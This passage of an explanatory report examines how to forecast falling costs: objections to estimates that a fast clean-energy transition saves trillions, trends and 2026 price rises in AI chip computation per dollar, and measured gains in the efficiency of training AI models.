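| Solar power starts at $49 per megawatt-hour, not $57 | Fast transition saves $7–10 trillion at a 4% discount rate |
| Nuclear power starts at $70 per megawatt-hour, not $90 | A nuclear-led transition still costs more than the fast one |
| Useful energy grows by 1% or 3% a year, not 2% | Main results hold |
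| Clean technologies follow Moore's law, not Wright's | Fast transition saves more |
| Oil and gas prices fall to early twentieth-century levels | No transition sometimes has the lowest expected cost |

In the last case, half of the simulated long-run oil prices are below about $30 a barrel. The fast transition still has the lower median cost for every discount rate and end date tested, but not always the lower average, because a few runs with very expensive clean technologies raise it. Way and colleagues doubt that such low oil prices could last without a transition, since oil and gas were that cheap when the world used about a hundredth as much of them. Competition from clean energy could force prices down, but only if people bought far less fossil fuel.

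### Objections to the estimate

Solar and wind farms do not produce power on demand, and Baumgärtner and Farmer acknowledge that the usual measure of their cost, the average lifetime cost per unit of electricity, ignores this. Way and colleagues therefore also count the cost of batteries, hydrogen-based fuels for long-term storage, and a larger grid. They estimate that in 2050 a fast transition would make the grid cost $140 billion a year more than it would without a transition, but the whole energy system would cost $514 billion a year less. The extra grid cost would have to more than quadruple to cancel that year's saving. Oxford Smith School (2023) likewise expects savings from electrification in Britain to outweigh the cost of integration. The estimate for long-term storage is less certain because it depends on electrolysers, which have the shortest and most volatile cost record of the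 four main clean technologies.

Material shortages could also slow cost declines. Way and colleagues see no major obstacle in raw materials, land or manufacturing capacity. They note that shortages raised solar costs in the mid-2000s and again around 2022, and say the random shocks in their forecasts allow for such setbacks. But those shocks reflect the experience of a much smaller industry, and shortages could be worse when clean technologies supply most of the world's energy.

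The assumption that financing costs will keep falling has weakened since 2022. Way and colleagues applied their experience curves to the full cost of solar and wind electricity, which includes interest and returns to investors. Past declines in that cost therefore include the effect of falling interest rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the yearly payment needed to recover an investment fell by about 1% a year in most countries from the 1990s to 2020. Interest rates then rose sharply, and Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the earlier fall was not a reliable trend. If a forecast includes a 1% annual decline that doesn't happen, it will be 26% too low after thirty years. Higher interest rates also make solar, wind and batteries more expensive at the same time, so a simulation will understate this risk unless its random shocks are correlated across technologies.

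Global averages hide large differences in financing. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the yearly payment ranges from 5% to 20% of the investment. If maintenance adds another 1% a year, electricity from identical solar farms with equal sunshine would cost 3.5 times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Critics can also question whether learning will last. ITIF (2022), an American technology policy institute, cautions that the effects of scale and learning eventually run out, perhaps without warning. Way and colleagues (2022) responded to the general argument for floor costs, saying that they knew of no evidence for such floors and would not impose any. Farmer, who worked on that study, and Baumgärtner have since forecast a floor for wind but none for solar, so the newer evidence mainly weakens the case for cheap wind.

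Way and Farmer (2023), in *A fast clean energy transition would save trillions*, stress that the world will realise the savings only if governments, investors and businesses deploy the technologies rapidly. In the fast transition, solar, wind and batteries grow for about another decade at rates slightly below their long-term averages. Way and colleagues argue that these averages already reflect the political and practical barriers each industry had to overcome. This argument is stronger for solar power, which has grown quickly for decades, than for electrolysers. The planned path for electrolysers matched an industry estimate of about 12 gigawatts by 2025, yet Atouife and Jenkins count only about 1 gigawatt of the PEM type, whose costs Way and colleagues used.

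### Changing the size or the direction of a result

Raising the discount rate from 1.4% to 5% shrinks the saving from a fast transition but does not eliminate it. The assumed decline in technology costs can determine whether the transition saves money at all. According to ITIF, energy transition models that kept technologies at their 2022 costs would show a very costly transition instead of a net benefit. Gimon and Aggarwal describe a similar change in studies by America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory. In 2012 the laboratory found that getting 80% of the country's electricity from renewables by 2050 would raise costs moderately. Two years later, a follow-up study that assumed lower technology costs found almost no extra cost.

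A cost error that would hardly matter in an estimate of the world's energy bill over fifty years can still reverse a comparison between two scenarios. At a discount rate of 1.4%, the fast transition costs $195 trillion and no transition costs $207 trillion. If the fast transition actually cost just over 6% more and the other figure were correct, the saving would disappear. Errors in the cost of solar power or the price of oil can change the result because the two scenarios use very different amounts of each, while errors that affect both totals in similar proportions, such as a wrong growth rate for energy demand, largely cancel out.

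## The price of AI computing hardware

AI developers train and run most models on specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia dominates this market with its graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which breakdowns exist.

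### From the price of a chip to the price of a FLOP

A company buys a chip once and uses it for years. Ignoring interest, the computation it gets for each dollar is

computation per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × lifetime / (purchase price + running costs)

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves over its life. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and costs about $40,000. Each dollar of its price would buy about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a year at full speed, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP over four years at one-third utilisation. If the chip draws 1,000 watts and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost about $3,500, or 9% of the chip's price.

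The assumed lifetime of the chips matters more. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report on chip rental prices, describes how companies disagree about whether AI chips stay useful for about three years or longer. Assuming six years instead of three doubles the computation per dollar, as much as about two years of hardware progress would, but a forecaster can count that gain only once.

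Using a rental price avoids having to guess the chip's lifetime, and the rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it rents for $2.74 an hour and runs at a third of full speed, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than half as much as with the purchased chip.

The answer also depends on how precisely the chip calculates. Chips store each value in a fixed number of bits, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses a 32-bit format (about seven decimal digits) throughout, which makes chips from different years comparable but leaves out the gains from the shorter formats that AI developers now use. Epoch AI instead multiplies operations per second by bits per value, so a chip gets the same score if it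 handles twice as many values of half the length.

Even this correction is incomplete. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's B300 chip as 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the chip's corrected score is still about 55% higher when it is based on the 4-bit speed.

### Estimates of the trend

Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, or grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year. In November 2026, its *Trends in AI* listed a newer estimate of 1.49 a year since 2023, close to the factor of 1.5 that Genewein and colleagues use. After ten years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation at the older rate and 54 times as much at the newer one.

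For the newer estimate, Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips that companies bought each quarter and divided it by what they paid, after inflation. The fitted trend in performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, while the first and last quarters alone imply about 40%. Growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then about 100% a year as buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its successor, Blackwell. The three years of data therefore contain one large change of generation, and the interval does not allow for the chance that the next one will bring a much smaller gain.

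Nearly all of the gain came from newer designs, because existing chips hardly got cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so its performance per dollar improved by about 8% a year after inflation. A longer comparison supports the faster rate, at least for Nvidia's flagship chips. The GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 after inflation, but it is about 200 times as fast. This 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years is again about 49% a year.

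Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that different parts of the same chips changed at very different rates. In the table, memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, if half the numbers are zero | 50% | 57-fold |
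| 16-bit arithmetic | 41% | 31-fold |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 31% | 15-fold |
| Memory capacity | 9% | 2.4-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% | 2.1-fold |

The prices behind these rates are uncertain because large buyers negotiate privately. The researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar calculations. They contrast their results with a study by Baily and colleagues, in which the price of computation fell by 24% a year across a wider range of GPUs. At that rate, a dollar buys 32% more computation each year, which is almost exactly the researchers' own rate for 32-bit arithmetic.

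### Which gains can happen again

For decades, chips improved mainly because manufacturers fitted more, smaller transistors (tiny switches) into the same area. This makes computation cheaper only if the cost of manufacturing that area rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argued in 2023 that progress on transistor density had lagged behind Moore's law since about the 14-nanometre generation of chips, and that progress on the cost of a logic gate (a small group of transistors) had lagged since about the 28-nanometre generation. Manufacturers can still raise density, but they now work at a scale approaching that of individual atoms, and each step lowers costs less than it once did.

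Lowering numerical precision provides a largely one-time gain. Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. By the rough rule that halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, going from 32 bits to 4 makes it eight times as fast. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Even one-bit numbers, if AI models could work with them, would make chips at most another four times as fast.

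A forecaster who extrapolates "Huang's law" will greatly overestimate future gains in AI chips. The law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes a thousandfold increase in chip speed between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024, and that the 2024 figure also assumes half the numbers are zero. These changes account for a factor of about eight. Without them, speed grew by a little over 80% a year, and buyers paid more for each chip.

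Better chip design has contributed both lasting and one-time gains. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and "tensor cores", which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Without that increase, the 41% rate in the table would be about 24%. Nvidia has also converted much of the chip area once used for high-precision scientific work to AI arithmetic, and the B300 has little of that area left to convert. Combining two pieces of silicon in one chip raises its speed but uses more silicon, so speed per dollar rises less.

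Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed has outgrown memory bandwidth by about 32% a year. Bandwidth matters because a chip normally has to read all of the model parameters it uses to produce each token. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for Nvidia's B200, so the chip can read 100 gigabytes of parameters at most 80 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading of the parameters for all of them, but it must also read each user's stored conversation separately. Engineers can still improve memory, but it is already the most expensive component of an AI chip.

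Prices can also fall because manufacturers accept lower margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, but the price customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's high margin. If margin made up 70% of a chip's price, selling the chip at cost would raise its performance per dollar as much as three years of improvement at 49% a year, but the seller could not repeat the cut.

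### The case for slower and for faster progress

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they report will continue, because much of the progress came from measures, such as lower precision and multi-part chips, that may soon bring diminishing returns. The slow improvement in memory and in the cost of transistors supports their doubt.

Physical limits are a weaker reason to expect a slowdown soon. *GATE* puts the maximum computation per dollar at 10²³ FLOP per dollar per year, about 100,000 times its starting value. Computation per dollar would reach this limit in 44 years if it grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, and in 29 years at a factor of 1.49. The limit is optimistic, since *GATE*'s figures imply electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and an energy efficiency about 17 times the one the paper gives for 16-bit arithmetic. *GATE* also warns that other bottlenecks could stop progress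 before energy does.

One argument for faster progress is that chips could become more specialised. Bitcoin miners use chips that perform a single function and are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that AI has no single fixed function, but expects large gains if developers settle on a few standard operations. It also argues that chips could keep getting cheaper after their designs stop improving, because manufacturers could spread the cost of research and factories over longer production runs.

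Some specialisation is already under way. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia system that runs the arithmetic-heavy and memory-heavy phases of inference on separate groups of chips, which raises useful output without raising peak speed. To capture such gains, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The resulting index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, gives the GB300 eight times the capacity of the H200, a late Hopper chip.

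Epoch AI's price estimates, which do not separate the H200 from the H100, imply that a GB300 costs roughly 1.6 times as much as either. The gain per dollar is about fivefold, compared with 2.3-fold for peak arithmetic. Nvidia advertises up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, but that figure is for a different model and workload and measures output per unit of power, not per dollar. In a test with the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the throughput predicted from the index. On the index, Nvidia's next major chip has only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, so a forecaster should not expect another eightfold gain.

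Competition could make prices fall faster. By 2025, AMD's best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, and Google has begun selling its chips to outside customers. But Nvidia's software is still more widely used, which makes it costly for customers to switch. New kinds of hardware, such as chips that compute with light, might bring larger gains, but they have no cost history from which to estimate a rate of decline.

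### Rising prices in 2026

While chips kept improving, the cost of renting them rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices had risen since January 2026 by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In other data, the B200's price rose less, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August.

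Such differences are common because rental price series measure different things. In mid-October, the average price paid to rent an H100 was $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). An analyst who compared a transaction price from one month with an advertised price from the next could find a 29% rise even if neither had changed.

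Using one company's price list avoids this problem. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its prices on 1 October. The table combines Nebius's hourly prices with the bandwidths SemiAnalysis lists to show how much data each chip can read from memory per dollar.

| Chip | Price before | Price after | Terabytes per dollar before | Terabytes per dollar after |
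|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 3,130 | 2,680 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 3,840 | 3,200 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 4,030 | 3,390 |

Newer chips are better value than older ones at any one time, but the price rise cancelled most or all of that benefit for customers who switched. Moving from an H100 rented in September to a B200 rented in October increased bandwidth per dollar by only 8%, and moving from an H200 reduced it by 12%.

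Memory is one cause of the scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could get more logic by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but to get more high-bandwidth memory they had to wait for manufacturers to expand production or convert lines that served other products. AI demand also raised memory prices in other industries. In December 2025, an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between supply and demand the largest in 25 years. Nebius raised its charge for ordinary computer memory by 41%.

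Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Better AI models may even raise chip rents, because an hour on an old chip is worth more when a model can do more with it. The cost of the work a chip does can therefore fall while its rent rises.

Scarcity also affected the finances of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that, in its November filing, Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports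 $567 million loss* (2026), but customer demand had exceeded its available capacity.

The $5 billion is the full bill for that capacity, including what it would have cost at usual prices. If short-term capacity cost 50% more than usual, buying at short notice added about $1.7 billion. The loss also included a $2 billion charge for matching donations, which was larger than the loss itself. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about $1.48 to $0.58 per dollar of revenue in a year. The filing is good evidence that computation was scarce, but it does not show that AI was becoming more expensive to provide.

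A forecast of what a company will pay for AI hardware next year has to account for scarcity. Over ten years, scarcity may matter less, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, as happened after the solar material shortage of the 2000s. How soon the scarcity eases depends on whether demand keeps outgrowing the new supply.

### More capacity is not the same as lower cost

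Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. This figure covers all AI chips sold to date, so it rises when companies buy more chips, even if the chips are no better or cheaper. It therefore doesn't show that costs fell 4.6-fold.

Peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year. The average unit of peak capacity could therefore serve about 77% more agents (4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.77), largely because Blackwell chips made up more of the total. This efficiency gain does not account for the price of the chips.

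New purchases are a better basis for estimating changes in cost. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the cost of capacity fell only if spending rose less than 3.3-fold. If spending rose by 56%, as it did between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's data, a dollar bought about 2.1 times as much capacity.

### What Wright's law would predict

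Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues relate performance per dollar to the date rather than to production, so they do not test Wright's law. Their trends can still illustrate the learning rates it would imply. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If this approximates growth in cumulative production, and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, then the exponent b in Wright's law is ln 1.49/ln 3.3, or about a third, which gives a learning rate of 21%. If performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year instead, the learning rate would be 14%.

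These learning rates look ordinary, but they depend on counting units of computation rather than chips. Counting chips would give a negative learning rate, because the launch price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022 as production grew. The rates also depend on which products are included. AI chips are made in the same factories as phone and computer chips, so some of the relevant experience comes from products that the 3.3-fold figure excludes.

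Under Wright's law, hardware progress would depend on how fast spending grows. More spending adds to cumulative production, which lowers the cost of computation, so the next dollar adds even more production. If spending grows steadily at a logarithmic rate s, performance per dollar eventually improves at the rate

g = bs/(1 − b)

If b is one third, g is half of s. Spending growth of 2.2-fold a year would then produce the observed 49% annual progress, but spending growth of 20% a year would produce less than 10%. Under the generalised Moore's law, progress would continue at 49% a year in both cases. Recent growth in spending is unlikely to last, so the choice of law could matter more for AI chips than it did for solar power.

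The short record does not favour Wright's law. In Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips roughly tripled in 2024 and grew by about 63% in 2025, while performance per dollar rose by 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. Performance per dollar improved faster in 2025, despite slower spending growth, because Blackwell chips reached buyers in large numbers that year. A fair test would need to cover several chip generations and separate the effect of production on cost from the effect of cheaper computation on demand.

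## The computation needed to train AI to a given ability

Training also gets cheaper as algorithmic efficiency improves. Researchers can measure the improvement by plotting performance against training computation. A better method moves the curve to the left, and the compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it moves. If an old method needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the gain is fourfold. A single number describes the improvement only if this factor is the same at every level of performance. If the new curve is steeper, the gain is larger for more capable models.

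Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained newer image-recognition models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012, and counted the computation used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. If AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, the same accuracy would have taken about 10¹⁶ FLOP in 2019. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

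The measured gain depends on how well researchers trained each model. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the learning rate fell in training the later models, which often made these models look two to four times more efficient.

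The cost of training and the computation it needs can also fall by very different amounts. In a public contest to train an image model to a higher accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the computation needed for that accuracy. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips also lowered the cost, but gains from better use are limited because a chip can't run at more than full speed.

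### Estimates from published models

Retraining models is expensive, so later researchers relied on published results. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model relating the accuracy of more than a hundred image models to their training computation, amount of data and year. They estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

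They also estimated the halving time separately for different accuracies. It was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84% and only 20 days at 88%. The last figure implies that the computation needed falls about 250,000-fold a year. But early designs might never have reached 88% with any amount of computation, in which case there is no earlier requirement to measure the fall from. An analyst can get almost any rate by choosing a target that only recent models reach.

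For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. In simplified form, they assume that the prediction error is

L = A/(N_eff)^α + B/(D_eff)^β

Here N_eff is the number of parameters, N, and D_eff is the amount of training data, D, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows steadily with time. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in N and D multiply. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data needed halved every 12, the computation needed would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

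The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The ten best-fitting versions of the statistical model together gave a similar median but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Halving time | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image models | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
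| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |

Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 3 for algorithms, which is close to the last estimate. But small differences in halving time compound. Ho and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which corresponds to a halving time of 7.5 months. With a halving time of 8.4 months, the gain would be about 7,400-fold.

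The study's data include no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold. Training runs also grew while methods improved, so the effects of the two are as hard to separate as those of production and time in an experience curve. The model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the study's first author, acknowledges in an Epoch AI newsletter that this is clearly false. He cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting this assumption might reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

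### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments can directly separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and retrained it with its modern features replaced by older ones, one at a time. Most features made little difference. For example, a newer way of representing word order saved about 30% of the computation (a 1.44-fold gain).

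The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four innovations made since 2017 gives a 3.4-fold gain, but restoring all four together produced only a 1.3-fold gain. A forecaster who multiplies the savings reported in separate papers will therefore probably overstate total progress, especially since Gundlach and colleagues found that a method's inventors tend to report larger gains than later testers do.

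The switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, behaved differently. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. This is the steeper curve described above. If error falls with computation as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, then the computation the old design needs to match the new one grows as C^(q/p), and the efficiency gain grows as

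gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

The gain is constant only when p and q are equal. The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide computation between model size and data, also helps large models more.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the size of each year's largest training runs. The extrapolated results account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. This is the product of a gain of about 2,700-fold that depends on scale and a gain of about 2.6-fold that holds at any scale.

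Most of the measured gain therefore came from using a few better designs in ever larger runs. Suppose developers adopt the transformer and never improve it, while the computation in the largest runs grows 4.2-fold a year. Efficiency would still appear to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it wouldn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The apparent gain is a saving relative to enormous LSTMs that nobody trained, and next year's transformer would need just as much computation to reach a given ability.

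This matters most to a forecaster who expects training runs to stop growing. If the 2.23-fold yearly rate continued anyway, efficiency would improve 55-fold in five years. If only the scale-independent part continued, at its average pace since 2012, the improvement would be about 1.5-fold. The choice resembles the one between Moore's and Wright's laws. Ho and colleagues make efficiency depend on the date, but the experiments suggest that much of it depends on how much computation developers use.

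The lower figure is probably too pessimistic. The experiments do not account for a further factor of about 3.2 in the 22,000-fold estimate, which may come from better data and many small innovations. If that entire factor also held at any scale, the yearly gain would be 21% instead of 9%, and the five-year improvement would be about 2.6-fold. Researchers with a fixed supply of computation might also look for different innovations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which better algorithms raise ability only until they outgrow the available computation, but it adds that developers in that position might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

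The scale-dependent share is uncertain. The estimate extrapolates from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²³ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain.

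OpenAI's GPT-2 provides a small-scale check in dollars. Training it cost about $43,000 in 2019, at the cloud prices of the time. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, so the cost fell 2.5-fold a year on average. Hardware progress accounts for 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year, which leaves about 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year for everything else, including much better data. None of the decline came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

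### The cost of catching up

Estimated declines are much faster when researchers measure how little computation a newcomer needs to match a recent model. Scher's 2025 estimate, which Epoch AI includes in its survey of the evidence, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index combining ten benchmarks, Scher found the model that had reached the score with the least training computation by each date, and fitted a line through these models. Across the scores, the median decline in the computation needed was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

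Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a decline. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training computation. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold decline per year.

A critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had apparently made up for weaker methods with more computation. Any efficient model that later matched them would look like a breakthrough. When Scher repeated the calculation without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection.

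The broader worry about outliers is still reasonable, because the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an even more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation, which would be a fall of more than 200 million-fold if compounded over twelve months. The gap mostly reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies, not a fivefold improvement in methods in a month. Scher's best guess for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

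Ho now also favours a faster rate than the 2024 study estimated. His best guess is 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. These estimates include improvements that the earlier study excluded, so they don't by themselves show that progress in algorithms has accelerated.

### Data, distillation and post-training

Better training data can lower the computation needed even if the algorithm stays the same. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the measured gains, though he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. Ho and colleagues could not separate the effects of data and algorithms, because cleaner data and a better algorithm have the same effect in their model.

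*Pretraining progress is mostly data* separates the effect of better data from that of better model design. The researchers took one published model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, less than the 44-fold reduction expected if the two effects multiplied.

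The joint gain, 1.57-fold a year, is well below the rate for large language models. The experiment may miss innovations that help only at scale, including those that make very large runs possible. It may also overstate the value of better data for frontier models, since poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can benefit from quantity alone. Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve the data only to a limited extent. A forecaster who expects data to keep lowering costs therefore has to explain where better data will come from.

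Developers can reduce the computation needed to train a model through distillation, in which they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. This 33-fold saving excludes the teacher's own training. If the teacher cost $100 and each student costs $3, the average cost per student, including the teacher, is $103 for one student and $13 for ten.

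A forecast of the cost of reaching an ability for the first time should include the cost of training the teacher model, although an estimate for a company that can use an existing teacher can leave it out. Distillation can keep lowering the cost of a given ability only if the students or the technique keep improving. A stronger teacher may produce a better student of the same size, so part of the fall in catch-up costs probably depends on someone else continuing to pay for larger models.

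Post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run, has become another large source of gains. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts.

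Gains from post-training are hard to convert into a rate of cost decline. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with about ten times more computation in the main training run. But these models also use much more computation per answer. And developers rarely publish how much computation post-training takes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from efficiency and how much from using more computation.

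### Why frontier runs cost more

The cost of training AI to a given ability can fall steeply while the most advanced models become more expensive, because developers use the savings to train more capable models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Genewein and colleagues give a longer-run figure of about fourfold a year.

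A rented H100 provides about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $250 million, excluding salaries, data, failed runs and the many experiments that precede a final run. If the computation used in the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year and hardware price-performance improves by 49% a year, the cost of that run grows about 2.7- to 3.4-fold a year. At the upper rate, it would rise from $250 million to about $9 billion after three years.

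The table shows the cost of matching today's $250 million model after the same three years, again assuming hardware improves by 49% a year.

| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | Scale-independent gains in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues | $58 million |
| 2.7-fold | Estimate by Ho and colleagues | $4 million |
| 16-fold | Scher's median for catching up | $18,000 |

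The last row extrapolates a rate from a short, noisy record and excludes the cost of any teacher model. Even so, the cost falls in all three rows, while the cost of the frontier training run rises.

Developers who want to lead can't wait for training to need less computation, since by then their rivals will have moved on. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training computation, and only modestly to better methods. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it reduced the computation needed to reach existing abilities. The study also found that part of the efficiency gain is specific to individual developers, so an outsider may not get the full saving at once.

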